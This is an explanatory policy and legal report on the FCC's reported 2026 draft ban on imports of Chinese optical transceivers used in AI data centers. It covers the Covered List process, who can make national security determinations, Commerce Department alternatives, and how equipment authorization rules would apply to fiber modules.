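# The FCC's planned import ban on Chinese optical transceivers: legal authority, procedure and scope

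## What was reported in August 2026

On 4 August 2026, Reuters reported that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, was drafting a ban on imports of new models of Chinese optical transceivers. These small modules turn electrical signals into light for optical fiber and back again, and AI data centers use very large numbers of them to link their machines. By 11 November the FCC had not addressed the subject publicly, according to a later Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026). Most public information about the plan therefore comes from anonymous sources.

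Reuters cited four sources in its August story, which Gulf Times ran as *Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say* (2026). They said the measure would bar imports of new models only and would take effect on publication, which officials hoped would happen "this year". Officials wanted to stop Chinese firms from stealing data, installing malware or disrupting service at US data centers, and to act before Chinese technology became embedded in the supply chain. The sources also stressed that the FCC could still change or shelve the restriction. On 18 November, Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *Trump's China data centre curb advances despite Amazon, Google, Meta lobbying* (2026) that the plan was moving forward but that the administration might still drop it.

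POLITICO published its own report the same day. *Trump's China crackdown could target AI data center gear* (Hendel and Desrochers, 2026) cited three industry officials familiar with the internal deliberations. Their account was more tentative: the administration was still weighing whether to bar the equipment. They said the government could place transceivers on a list of foreign companies and gear that it considers a national security risk, and they worried about how far a ban might reach. Although the two newsrooms may have spoken to some of the same people, their reports together are good evidence that officials were working on a ban, but much weaker evidence of what it would contain.

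Investors reacted at once. Shares in Zhongji Innolight, one of the two biggest Chinese makers of these modules, fell by as much as 16 percent on 5 August, according to the *South China Morning Post*, cited in Stanciuc's *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says* (2026). Shares of North American suppliers rose sharply, according to Caixin's *U.S. Drafts Ban on Chinese Optical Modules, Exposing Mutual Supply Chain Risks* (2026).

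### A draft, not a published proposal

The FCC has not published a proposed rule containing the ban that Reuters described, though many accounts call it a "proposed ban". In US administrative practice, an agency makes a proposal by publishing the rule it has in mind, explaining its legal authority, and giving outsiders a set period to comment before it adopts a final version. A draft is an internal paper that officials can rewrite or abandon without telling anyone. Because no text is public, any statement about the ban's legal basis is an inference from what the anonymous sources told reporters and from how the FCC handled earlier bans.

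Within days, press descriptions of the draft became less precise. On 5 August Caixin wrote in its first paragraph that the FCC was "reportedly drafting" a ban, but in its second it referred to "proposed curbs". Electronics360's *FCC seeks to ban Chinese optical transceivers* (2026), dated 7 August, called the draft a "rule". The technology site Tom's Hardware first ran a cautious headline, *US mulling ban on key Chinese networking tech*, but the article said the FCC was "working on a ruling". By 11 August the site had published Martindale (2026), *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers*, although the FCC had taken no public step on transceivers in between that would explain the change to "proposes". Three months later, Kitson (2026) was still calling the ban "proposed" in *Microsoft opposes proposed US ban on Chinese data centre components*.

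Some retellings also described the plan as broader than Reuters had reported. Leong (2026), in *Trump Admin Prepares Massive Ban On Chinese Data Center Tech*, extended it to servers and storage arrays and said the Commerce Department might issue it. Reuters' headline may have encouraged this, because "data center devices" could mean almost any equipment in a data center. But Reuters attributed the plan to the FCC, and its November summary of the August story mentioned only transceivers.

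The reported ban is easy to confuse with FCC documents from the same period. On 7 August, three days after the Reuters story, the FCC published a further notice of proposed rulemaking (FNPRM), which proposes rules in an open proceeding and invites comment. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *The FCC's Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026), summarized it as a broad tightening of the FCC's approval system for electronic equipment, with comments due by 8 September. The firm treated the transceiver ban as a separate matter that the administration was "reportedly" drafting and the FCC had not announced.

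In an earlier proposal, from 2025, the FCC asked whether it should refuse approval to equipment that includes certain component parts, and gave optical transceivers as one example, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes regulations. That question was about parts inside other products, whereas the plan that Reuters reported would ban imports of the modules themselves. In September 2026 the FCC completed a separate set of equipment rules that left transceivers out, which led to headlines such as *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs as NPO, CPO battle* (Lee and Cheng, 2026), but the August plan was still under consideration two months after it was reported.

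### What an optical transceiver does

Suppose an AI chip in one rack must send data to a chip in another rack, 50 meters away. The data travels as electrical pulses over a short copper cable to a switch, which reads the address on each packet of data and chooses the port to send it through. An optical transceiver plugged into that port converts the electrical signal into light by varying the brightness of laser light in step with the signal. The light travels through a glass fiber to a second transceiver, plugged into another switch near the destination, where a detector turns it back into electrical pulses. That switch then forwards them to the receiving chip. Because traffic flows in both directions, each module contains both a transmitter and a receiver, which together give the transceiver its name.

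In many data centers the servers also have optical modules, so the light path begins one step earlier. Copper remains common for the shortest links because it is cheap and needs little power over a meter or two. But at the speeds AI clusters use, an electrical signal fades within a few meters of cable, and a large data center has to send data across entire halls. The speed and energy advantages that Tom's Hardware attributes to optics apply over these longer distances.

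Manufacturers sell modules by speed. An 800-gigabit module carries 800 billion bits per second in each direction, or 100 gigabytes, since a byte is eight bits. A 1.6-terabit module carries twice as much. An AI model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Moving it would take 1.4 seconds over one 800-gigabit link running at its full rate, and 0.7 seconds over a 1.6-terabit link.

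A typical 800-gigabit module divides its data among eight lanes, each carrying 100 gigabits per second. The light in each lane takes one of four brightness levels, so each pulse carries two bits and each lane needs roughly 50 billion pulses per second. Modules get faster mainly through faster lanes. For example, eight lanes at 200 gigabits per second carry 1.6 terabits per second. Speed could also be used to define which modules the ban covers. In November, Reuters reported that officials were considering a threshold of 3.2 terabits per second, a class of module that factories do not yet make in volume.

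The number of modules grows with the number of chips. Kwon (2026), in *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'*, explained that operators want thousands of AI chips to work as one machine. No single switch has enough ports to connect them all, so engineers stack switches in layers. For every chip to send at full speed at the same time, each layer needs about as much capacity as the one below it, or roughly one full-speed link per chip at every level.

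A network of 100,000 chips with three layers of switches needs roughly 400,000 transceivers if copper connects the chips to the first layer. Fiber connects the first layer to the second and the second to the third, which makes two optical links per chip, and each link needs a transceiver at both ends. If fiber also connects the chips to the first layer, the total rises to 600,000. Real networks often use fewer links between the upper layers, which lowers the total, but at four transceivers per chip, a site with 500,000 chips would need two million. This is consistent with Reuters' report that some data centers need millions of transceivers.

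A shortage of modules can therefore hold up far more expensive equipment. John Miller, general counsel of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group lobbying against the ban, told Reuters that cloud companies had already bought many of the AI chips for their planned data centers and that the chips could sit unused until transceivers arrived to connect them. How long any shortage would last is debatable, but the technical point is sound, because a chip that cannot exchange data with the others cannot work on a job spread across them.

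### The route the ban would probably take

The FCC can block imports through equipment authorization, the approval that most electronic devices need before anyone may import, market or sell them in the United States. This approval exists because electronic circuits emit radio-frequency energy, which can interfere with other equipment. It has a stricter form, certification, and a lighter one, the Supplier's Declaration of Conformity (SDoC). Both require testing, but only certification requires a laboratory that the FCC recognizes, according to the FCC's *Approval Guide*.

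The Covered List is the FCC's public list of communications equipment and services found to pose an unacceptable risk to US national security or to the safety of Americans. Congress created it in the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, and equipment on it cannot receive an authorization. The FCC keeps the list, but under the Act it must base the list "solely on specific determinations" by certain named sources outside the agency, according to the FCC's summary in the Federal Register (2025). Such a finding is called a national security determination.

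Under these rules, the likely sequence begins with a national security determination, by a body authorized to make one, that the transceivers pose an unacceptable risk. The FCC would then add them to the Covered List. After that, no new model of the listed kind could obtain the equipment authorization needed to import it lawfully. Models already authorized would normally stay legal to import and sell. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), described this pattern for the categories the FCC has listed so far, and added that any new variant of an approved device needs a new authorization.

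It is still an inference, though a well-supported one, that the ban would use the Covered List. POLITICO's three officials described a national security list, and Arnold & Porter judged that the government would "likely" use the Covered List. The FCC had also used it repeatedly in the preceding months, for foreign-made drones, consumer routers, power inverters and advanced robots. The details in the Reuters story fit too. The Covered List normally bans only new models, because it works by withholding new approvals, and a measure that takes effect on publication looks much more like a listing than an ordinary rule. The FCC added inverters to the list on 28 July 2026, and the FCC (2026) later attributed this to a determination by an interagency body. Arnold & Porter date that determination to 27 July. The FNPRM of 7 August, by contrast, gave the public a month to comment before the FCC could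 decide anything.

The ban's scope is harder to infer. Reuters wrote of "Chinese" transceivers, but the recent product listings apply to equipment produced in any foreign country, whatever the maker's nationality. Arnold & Porter expects that if the FCC followed that model, the ban would also cover modules that American companies design at home and assemble abroad. The draft is not public, and it could instead be aimed only at China or at particular Chinese companies.

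The FCC can prepare the paperwork for a listing, but it cannot add transceivers to the Covered List without a finding from another part of the government. No one has reported such a finding, and Reuters' November stories contain no sign that one had been made.

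## Who decides what goes on the Covered List

Section 2 of the Secure Networks Act (47 U.S.C. 1601) requires an outside finding. Under it, the FCC "shall" place communications equipment on the Covered List "if and only if" two conditions hold. The FCC therefore has to list a product that meets both conditions, even if its commissioners think that unwise, and may not list any other product, however dangerous they believe it to be.

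### The two conditions

The first condition is the national security determination, and the FCC must rely "exclusively" on it. The agency cannot supplement a weak finding with its own evidence, and nothing in the section lets it weigh the harm a ban would cause against the security risk. The industry's warning that AI chips could sit idle for lack of transceivers can therefore affect the decision only if it reaches the officials who make the determination before they send it to the FCC.

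The second condition concerns what the equipment can do. Any one of three capabilities is enough:

- routing or redirecting user data, or giving someone a view of the data that the equipment handles;
- letting someone remotely disrupt the network of a provider of "advanced communications service", which roughly means broadband;
- "otherwise posing" an unacceptable risk to national security or to the safety of Americans.

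An optical transceiver fits the first two awkwardly. The switch routes the traffic, not the module. But all the data on the link passes through the module, and much of the security case for a ban depends on the technical question of whether a hostile maker could use it to copy that data or cut the link. The network inside an AI data center also may not belong to a broadband provider.

In practice, the third capability makes these difficulties matter much less. When the FCC wrote its rules in 2020, it decided that a source's finding of unacceptable risk also establishes the third capability. Staff restated this reasoning in the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Status of the List* (2023), saying that if the source "has already performed this analysis", the FCC only has to copy the result onto the list. The Act's wording gives this reading some support, because Congress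 described the third capability in the same terms as the finding. But the reading makes the second condition almost redundant. In the version of the list that the FCC (2026) published on 28 July, a footnote limits each product category to equipment with one of the three capabilities. Because the third is among them, the footnote probably excludes very little.

Both conditions apply only to "communications equipment", which the Act and the FCC's rules define differently. Section 1608 of the Act, as reproduced on FindLaw, covers equipment that is "essential to the provision of advanced communications service". The FCC's definition, in eCFR's *§ 1.50001 Definitions*, covers any equipment used in fixed and mobile networks that provides such service, as long as it has electronic components. Service counts as advanced at 200 kilobits per second or more, which an 800-gigabit module far exceeds.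 It is less clear whether a module inside a private data center is "essential" to providing that service, and a court may have to decide.

### Who can make a determination

Section 1601(c) allows four sources:

- any executive branch interagency body with "appropriate national security expertise", such as the Federal Acquisition Security Council, which looks at supply-chain risks in government purchasing;
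- the Department of Commerce, acting under Executive Order 13873, a 2019 order on foreign technology in US supply chains;
- Congress, through a section of the defense authorization act for 2019 that defines certain Chinese telecommunications and surveillance equipment as covered;
- an "appropriate national security agency".

Five agencies count as national security agencies for this purpose: the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the Department of Defense (now the Department of War, or DoW), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the National Security Agency and the FBI. The State Department and the Treasury do not. Commerce qualifies only under a separate entry, and only when it uses the 2019 order.

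A determination from one source is enough, and that source can be a single agency. On 19 August 2026 DoW, acting alone, sent the FCC a determination that redefined the power inverters on the list. The FCC (2026) adopted the new definition a day later. So a ban on transceivers would not strictly need agreement between departments, although the White House has sought it for each new product category so far. In June, DoW put at least one major transceiver producer on its Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies, according to Arnold & Porter. That listing is a finding about the company's military ties, not the risk its equipment poses, so it would probably not satisfy section 1601 by itself.

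Congress can also pass a law requiring the FCC to list equipment. In December 2024, Congress gave the security agencies one year to assess equipment from two Chinese drone makers, DJI and Autel, and ordered the FCC to list that equipment if no agency reached a decision in time.

Most early entries on the list named companies. The first five, in March 2021, covered Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese manufacturers. Between late September 2022 and mid-December 2025 the FCC added only one entry, for the Russian software maker Kaspersky. In the following seven months it added four whole categories of foreign-produced goods. The White House had begun to supply a new kind of determination, while the text of section 1601 stayed the same.

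### What the FCC does when a determination arrives

The Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau, a staff office within the FCC, adds equipment to the Covered List. Section 1.50002 of the FCC's rules says the bureau "shall place" equipment on the list when the conditions for listing are met. The commissioners have delegated this authority to the bureau, so they do not vote on each addition. The bureau acts by public notice, a short document that it posts on the FCC's website.

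The notice of 28 July on inverters and advanced robots follows the usual pattern. A day after receiving two determinations from the interagency body, the bureau found that each was a "specific determination" under the Act, concluded that the FCC was "required" to list the equipment, accepted the body's definitions, and published the new list with the determinations attached. Goel, Inman and colleagues (2026) found in *Tip of the Spear*, an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, that updates usually follow a determination on the next business day.

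The FCC reads "shall place" as leaving it no discretion to disregard a determination. *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept* (2026), in the legal newspaper Law360, calls the agency "technically a mere implementer" but says its officials act as though they were largely in charge.

Nothing in the Act prevents the FCC from encouraging the agencies that can make determinations to do so, but this does not guarantee a result. In 2023 a House committee on China wrote to the FCC about cellular modules, the small parts that connect machines to mobile networks, and two FCC bureau chiefs passed the concern on to those agencies. Three years later the modules were still not on the list, and Goel and colleagues counted them among the likely next targets.

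The FCC can also be slow to act on a determination. In May 2025, its staff asked the public whether the list needed an update (FCC, 2025, in a later notice). The question concerned a Commerce determination on connected vehicles (Morgan Lewis, *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach*, 2026). More than a year later, the list of 28 July 2026 still had no entry for those vehicles. Commerce had already restricted them under its own rule, which may explain the delay. Even so, the episode suggests that determinations are not added to the list automatically. The FCC has acted within a day when the White House wrote a finding specifically for the Covered List, but slowly when the finding came from another agency's rule.

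This helps explain Reuters' report that the FCC was "drafting" a transceiver ban. The public notice is the one document that only the FCC can write, and its staff could prepare it while other officials work on the determination. FCC staff might also help with the technical definitions, since the bureau later has to apply them. Both suggestions are guesses, because no one has described the process on the record. The FCC's discretion is more visible after a listing, when it answers questions about what a definition covers and can waive some of its own rules.

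The Code of Federal Regulations' *Updates to the Covered List* also requires the bureau to remove or amend an entry when the source reverses or modifies its determination, unless another source still supports the listing. The White House could therefore lift a transceiver ban as quickly as it had imposed one, perhaps as part of a trade deal with China. If DoW had made a separate determination, it would have to withdraw that too.

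### How the White House convenes the interagency body

The FCC has said little publicly about the body behind the recent product listings. In July it wrote that the White House had convened the body and that its members included national security agencies named in the Act, but it did not name its chair or the officials who took part. In December 2025, the law firm Wiley Rein had already described the source of the drone determination as "unnamed" in *In Unexpected First of Its Kind Action FCC Adds All Foreign Produced*. The Act does not require more. It accepts "any" interagency body with the right expertise, so a group that the White House assembles for one product can qualify.

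Goel and colleagues link these determinations to the committee system of the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for foreign and military policy. President Trump reorganized that system on 20 January 2025 through the *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Organization of the National Security Council* (NSPM-1). The system has several levels, and a plan to restrict transceivers could pass through all of them or stop at one.

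The question would normally go first to a policy coordination committee, where officials at about the rank of assistant secretary work out options. A member of the NSC staff chairs the committee and invites the departments. The next level up is the Deputies Committee, made up of the second-ranking officials of the main departments, which can settle some questions itself. The national security advisor chairs the Principals Committee, which is made up of cabinet members. It reaches consensus only if every voting member present either backs the same option or formally abstains. If it cannot reach consensus and at least one voting member formally objects, the question goes to the full NSC, which the president chairs.

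A cabinet department that opposed the ban could therefore send the decision to the president. That makes it sensible for Microsoft and other cloud companies to take their objections to the White House, as Reuters reported they did in November.

NSPM-1 does not name the secretary of commerce as a member of the NSC, and the deputy secretary of commerce is not a regular attendee of the Deputies Committee. The FCC has no seat on either body. The committee chairs decide whom to invite and may consider "the need for secrecy on sensitive matters", so the departments that know most about the supply of transceivers could attend every meeting or none.

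The memorandum requires NSC staff to gather the relevant facts, consider a full range of views, and assess the risks and costs of each option. The committees keep minutes and record votes. But the memorandum does not require anyone to publish these records, notify affected companies or hear from them, so outsiders cannot check how well the staff did this work. The public sees only the finished determination, which in July ran to a few pages for each product, and only when the FCC publishes the listing.

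For the same reason, the lack of news about a transceiver determination is only weak evidence that none is coming soon. On the usual timetable, anyone who waited for a public determination before preparing would have no time to respond.

### What the Supreme Court changed in June 2026

Section 1601 divides the decision between security agencies that answer to the president and the FCC, which Congress set up to be partly independent of the White House. The Supreme Court reduced that independence on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about Trump's 2025 dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Court held, six to three, that the president may remove FTC commissioners without giving a cause. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, which had protected them since 1935.

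The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who uses that power must answer to the president, who must be able to dismiss them. It treated issuing binding regulations, deciding cases in-house and suing on behalf of the United States as executive acts. The ruling covers only the FTC, and on the same day the Court upheld Federal Reserve governors' protection from dismissal. But the FCC also writes binding regulations and decides cases. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), members of dozens of similar commissions "likely now serve at the pleasure of the President".

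The FCC had less legal protection to lose than the FTC. As Radio Ink's *SCOTUS* notes, the Communications Act never required a president to have cause to dismiss an FCC commissioner. The agency had also already moved closer to the White House in practice. In the Technology Policy Institute's *The “Particular Dangers” of Slaughter’s Impact on the FCC*, former FCC chief of staff Blair Levin described a widespread view that the ruling changes little, because the chairman, Brendan Carr, already regarded the FCC as part of the administration and did its most important work through the bureaus. Levin called that view reasonable but incomplete, mainly because of what presidential control could mean for broadcasters and the press.

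The president can probably remove FCC commissioners at will, but this changes little about the Covered List, because Congress already required the FCC to list a product once it received a valid determination. It matters more for the decisions left to the FCC. Commissioners who did not fear dismissal could ask whether a determination was specific enough, or whether transceivers in a private data center are communications equipment at all. They could also overrule the FCC's own bureau. According to Goel and colleagues, the FCC has argued in court that companies must ask the full commission to review a listing before they can sue. Those companies would now be asking commissioners whom the president can probably dismiss to review a listing based on a finding that the president's own staff arranged.

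On the day of the ruling, Anna Gomez, the only Democrat on the commission, warned of an agency that "defers to political winds rather than the record before it" (FCC, *Gomez on SCOTUS Decision on Independent Federal Commissions*, 2026). She was speaking of the FCC's work in general, but a Covered List decision has hardly any record to defer to beyond the determination itself.

Gomez's position is uncertain. In early November the commission had two Republicans and one Democrat, just enough for the three-member quorum it needs to hold a formal vote. Firing Gomez without a replacement would leave it unable to vote. The bureaus could continue much of their work, Levin wrote, but the Supreme Court has limited how far an agency can use delegation to get around a missing quorum. A listing made without a quorum would give opponents another argument against it.

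A third Republican would remove that obstacle. Trump nominated Danielle Thumann Severs, an aide to Carr, in August, and Senate Republicans hurried to hold a hearing before they lost their majority in January (Yildirim, 2026, *Senate Republicans Rush to Confirm Trump’s FCC Nominee*). The Senate Commerce Committee advanced the nomination on 18 November in a meeting that Democrats boycotted (Jacobson, 2026, *GOP Moves Thumann Severs FCC Pick Without Democrats*). If the Senate confirms Severs, Trump could dismiss Gomez and still have a working commission. Levin expects lawsuits over whether an all-Republican FCC would be lawful, because the Communications Act limits how many members may come from one party.

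### The Commerce Department's powers and its shelved plan

The Commerce Department was the more obvious agency to restrict Chinese equipment in data centers. Executive Order 13873, which Trump signed in May 2019, allows it to block or restrict the purchase, import, installation and use of information and communications technology from companies that a foreign adversary owns, controls or can direct. Since 2022, the Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services, within the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, has been dedicated to this work.

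The office became active in 2024. In June it banned Kaspersky's products, and in September it proposed a rule against connected vehicles and related technology tied to China or Russia, which it completed in January 2025. It also listed 16 broad areas of technology it wanted to examine, including advanced cloud services. In the fall of 2024, according to Law360, the Commerce Department gave notice that it intended to regulate cloud computing and data center products. By spring 2025, its official agenda included a more specific rule on "Networking Equipment and Services in Data Centers", according to Morgan Lewis. Optical transceivers would fit under that title, but Commerce never published a text showing whether it meant to include them.

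No rule appeared, and in February 2026 Reuters reported that the administration had shelved restrictions on sales of Chinese equipment for US data centers and several other measures against Chinese technology. The Standard ran the full story as *Trump pauses China tech bans ahead of Xi summit* (2026). Reuters' sources described the decisions as part of an effort to avoid antagonizing Beijing after Trump and Xi Jinping met in October 2025 and agreed a trade truce. At that meeting, China also promised to delay export restrictions on rare earths, metals that many high-technology products depend on.

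Two of the sources said that after the truce, managers told the office's staff to "focus on Iran and Russia". Some said progress had been slow even before then, because Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge, wanted approval from the White House and the commerce secretary first. In January 2026 the department removed the head of the office. Commerce did not comment on the change of focus, but said it was actively using its powers against risks from foreign technology.

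David Feith, who served in both Trump administrations, criticized the pause, telling Reuters that American data centers could become "remotely controlled islands of Chinese digital sovereignty". Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, thought the pause made sense while the administration wanted stable relations with China, since China had shown it was willing to use its control over rare earths as leverage.

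The shelved measure overlaps with the FCC's transceiver plan but apparently covered data center equipment more generally. No public evidence shows that one led to the other.

### Why the FCC and not Commerce

The two routes can overlap, because a Commerce determination under the 2019 order is one of the four findings that can put a product on the Covered List. For example, Commerce banned Kaspersky's products in June 2024, and the FCC added the company's software to the list in July. But a transceiver ban based only on the FCC's powers would differ from a Commerce rule in several ways.

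Lawyers disagree about whether the FCC or Commerce has broader powers. Goel and colleagues list breadth as their first reason to use the FCC, since most devices with electronic circuits need its authorization. Law360 is referring to the restrictions each agency can impose, rather than the range of products covered, when it calls the FCC's powers relatively narrow and those of Commerce "incredibly broad". A listing normally stops only new models, whereas Commerce could also, in principle, restrict the installation or use of Chinese modules that a data center already owns.

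The FCC is faster than Commerce once a determination exists. A bureau notice can follow within a day, whereas Commerce, after its preparatory work, took about four months to finalize its proposed connected vehicle rule. But a fair comparison would also count the time officials spend on the determination, which political hesitation can delay just as it delayed Commerce's rule. The transceiver plan was still unfinished more than three months after Reuters first reported it.

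Commerce's process is usually more open. For connected vehicles, it published a proposal, took comments and then issued a final rule with its reasons. The FCC bureau can list a product without any of those steps, and companies have to seek exemptions afterwards. But Commerce's agenda described the data center measure as an "interim final rule", which an agency can put into effect before it has dealt with public comments. If Commerce had gone ahead, operators might have had little more warning than they would get from the FCC.

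The sharpest legal difference is that Commerce has to show a link to a foreign adversary, which under its rules includes China, while section 1601 has no such test. The FCC could therefore list routers and inverters from every foreign country, including allies. The Secure Networks Act does use the phrase "foreign adversary" in section 1607 of the U.S. Code, but only for a program that shares security information with trusted companies.

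For transceivers, the choice of route could therefore determine which companies are restricted. An American company that assembles modules in Thailand, with no Chinese owner or supplier, would be outside Commerce's authority but subject to a ban on all foreign-produced modules. Commerce could restrict a Chinese-owned factory in Texas that used mostly American parts, though the ban would not cover it. A determination that named only Chinese producers would not affect the American company.

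These differences explain why officials might prefer the FCC in general, but they don't fully explain why it took over when it did. Law360 mentions turmoil and departures at the Bureau of Industry and Security, and speculation among practitioners that the office's careful methods were too slow. Both explanations are plausible, though the second rests on hearsay. Reuters' account of the truce suggests a more direct cause, which is that Commerce's leaders had told the responsible office to focus on other matters.

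The treatment of routers fits that account. In February 2026 Reuters reported that the administration had put on hold a proposed ban on routers from TP-Link, a California company that had split from a Chinese firm. On 23 March the FCC added new consumer routers from every foreign country to the Covered List. That measure may have been easier to issue during a truce because it did not single out China. A ban on Chinese transceivers alone would lack that advantage, and Beijing could respond with the same threat to rare-earth exports.

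## How a listing blocks imports

The FCC regulates radio emissions, and it can block imports of optical transceivers because their electronics emit radio energy. The rules are clear about what happens to a new model after a listing, but less clear about how fiber modules fit into the current approval system. Their place in that system could determine how much a ban affects existing models.

### Why a radio regulator controls imports

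Until 1968, the FCC could deal with radio interference from a device only by pursuing its operator, who had often bought it believing it was legal. A Senate report that year called the enforcement problem "tremendous", according to the FCC's *Third Report and Order and Third Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). The FCC asked for power over manufacturers and sellers, and Congress granted it in section 302 of the Communications Act.

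Section 302 (47 U.S.C. 302a) lets the FCC regulate devices that can emit enough radio energy "by radiation, conduction, or other means" to cause harmful interference. It also forbids anyone to manufacture, import, sell, ship or use a device that does not comply with the FCC's regulations. The statute itself therefore bans importing noncompliant devices, and the FCC sets the requirements by rule, including equipment authorization. The ban also applies to a cloud company that imports modules only for its own data centers.

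The detailed rules are in 47 CFR Part 2. Section 2.803 prohibits companies from marketing most devices that lack an authorization, and "marketing" includes advertising, leasing and importing for sale. Section 2.1204 lists the conditions for importing a device.

National security became part of this system much later. The Secure Networks Act stopped carriers from spending certain federal subsidies on listed equipment, but did not itself ban imports of it. In June 2021 the FCC proposed to refuse authorization to that equipment as well. Congress passed the Secure Equipment Act in November, while the FCC was still considering its proposal. The Act identified the FCC's proceeding by docket number and ordered the agency to adopt such rules, which it did in 2022. The FCC's (2023) Federal Register summary describes a ban on authorizing, marketing and importing listed equipment.

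The 2021 Act fills a gap in the FCC's older powers. Section 302 is mainly about interference, and a Chinese module can meet every emission limit. The FCC argues that section 302 also lets it consider security, because it must regulate in the "public interest". But it does not need that argument to refuse listed equipment, because Congress told it in the 2021 Act not to review or approve applications for such equipment.

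### From application to refused entry

Certification is one of the two usual ways for a new device to reach the US market. The applicant sends test results to a telecommunication certification body, a private organization that reviews applications under FCC rules. The applicant must also sign a statement that the equipment is not on the Covered List, disclose whether it is itself named on that list, and name an agent in the United States who can receive legal papers. An approved product gets an FCC ID, which anyone can look up in a public database.

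Nobody outside the company reviews a Supplier's Declaration of Conformity (SDoC), and the FCC neither receives a filing nor keeps a record of it. A "responsible party" in the United States ensures that the product has passed its tests, keeps the records and supplies a compliance statement with the product. If the manufacturer is abroad, the importer is normally the responsible party.

Section 2.903 prohibits listed equipment from obtaining authorization by either route. A supplier can no longer declare that a new model complies, and an applicant for certification cannot truthfully sign the required statement. When the FCC (2026) revised the inverter entry in August, it reminded applicants that signing would certify that the product was not one of the inverters described in the notice.

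Section 2.1203 requires the importer, the recipient of the goods or their customs broker to determine that an imported device meets one of the import conditions. The two main conditions are that the device has an authorization, or that it needs none and complies with the FCC's other rules. A new listed module meets neither, so US Customs and Border Protection can refuse it entry. Morrison Foerster lists fines, cease-and-desist orders and seizure among the possible consequences of importing listed equipment without an authorization. The FCC does not have to prove intent, but before it proposes a fine against a company that holds no FCC authorization, it must send the company a citation and give it a chance to stop.

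Listed equipment can still be imported under some narrower conditions. A company may bring in up to 4,000 unauthorized units of one model for testing, product development or judging whether the model would sell. Other conditions cover trade shows, goods for re-export and equipment solely for the US government. The FCC acknowledged in July 2026 that these conditions do not distinguish listed equipment from other equipment, and proposed cutting the testing allowance for listed equipment to 40 units. Even the present allowance would be of little use to a data center operator, because it would cover only about one percent of the modules in a network of 100,000 chips and does not permit importing them to run the network.

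These rules are hard to enforce at the border. A module with an SDoC has no FCC ID, so a customs officer cannot check it against the database. The FCC also has not routinely collected information about where products are made. In July 2026 it ordered Odyssey Robot, a drone company, to explain why the company should keep its authorizations, alleging that it had falsely claimed to manufacture in the United States. Staff discovered the problem only because Odyssey had named an American assembler, which the rules did not require, and the assembler denied doing the work. A small reseller might risk importing banned modules, though large cloud companies probably would not.

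### How the rules classify a fiber module

The FCC's rules on radio energy cover a transceiver's electronics but not its light. Many data center modules use infrared light with a wavelength of 1,310 nanometers, which has a frequency of about 229,000 gigahertz. The FCC's definition of radio energy covers frequencies only up to 3,000 gigahertz. The electronics fall under section 15.3(k) of the rules, which defines a "digital device" as an unintentional source of radio energy that uses digital techniques and timing signals faster than 9,000 pulses per second. Each lane of a typical 800-gigabit module runs at more than five million times that rate.

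Section 302 therefore allows the FCC to regulate fiber modules. But some digital electronics don't need their own authorization, and part 15, which covers most unlicensed devices, doesn't name optical transceivers. How the rules treat a module depends mainly on how it is sold.

A pluggable module sold by itself probably needs an SDoC. Section 15.101 generally allows that route for digital devices and their peripherals, and the definition of a peripheral includes a part inside a digital device that connects it to outside equipment "by wire or cable", as a transceiver in a switch port does. The counterargument is that the definition was written for computers and copper cables. It describes a peripheral as exchanging data with a central processing unit, which fits a printer better than a module in a switch, and a glass fiber does not carry radio energy out of the switch as copper can. Manufacturers'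 data sheets commonly state that modules meet the part 15 emission limits. This fits the SDoC reading but does not prove it, since customers would want modules with low emissions anyway to keep their switches within the limits.

An optical component built permanently into a switch probably needs neither certification nor its own SDoC. Under the rules, a part entirely inside another device's enclosure is a "subassembly", and the emission limits apply to the finished product. The supplier of a switch with built-in optics would test the whole switch and complete an SDoC for it. The same applies to a switch sold with pluggable modules already installed, but selling those modules separately would raise the peripheral question again.

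Certification is mainly for equipment that transmits radio signals on purpose, so an ordinary fiber module does not need it. The one exception is that companies named on the Covered List must use certification for all their equipment, even products that would otherwise be exempt. The FCC has also proposed requiring certification for every product in a listed category, whoever makes it.

A manufacturer could not avoid a listing's effects by showing that its modules are exempt from equipment authorization. Section 2.903 applies to equipment "that would otherwise be exempt from equipment authorization", and the FCC decided in 2022 that listed products cannot rely on an exemption. Exempt modules could even be worse off than authorized ones, because a previously authorized model normally stays on the market under its authorization and an exempt module has none. Read literally, the rules could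 block exempt modules as soon as the listing appeared, including designs that had been on sale for years.

That result would conflict with Reuters' report that the ban would cover only new models. The FCC could avoid it by stating in its notice that models already on sale are unaffected, or by treating existing modules as authorized. If it did neither, a supplier that completed an SDoC would be safer than one that relied on the subassembly exemption.

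Timing would also matter for the SDoC. The FCC keeps no record of these declarations, so a supplier would need its own dated test reports and compliance statements to prove that it had finished before the listing. It could also complete declarations for modules it planned to sell later, if the designs were final. No outside body has to approve the declarations, so a supplier with some warning of a ban could do this quickly.

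### What would change the day after a listing

Suppose the FCC listed all foreign-produced optical transceivers on the same terms as its recent product listings. An American company has been importing an 800-gigabit module from a factory in Thailand, and completed an SDoC for it the year before the listing.

On Tuesday the company could still import and sell the unchanged module. The listing would not limit the quantity or set an end date, so the company could order more from the factory as well as sell its existing warehouse stock.

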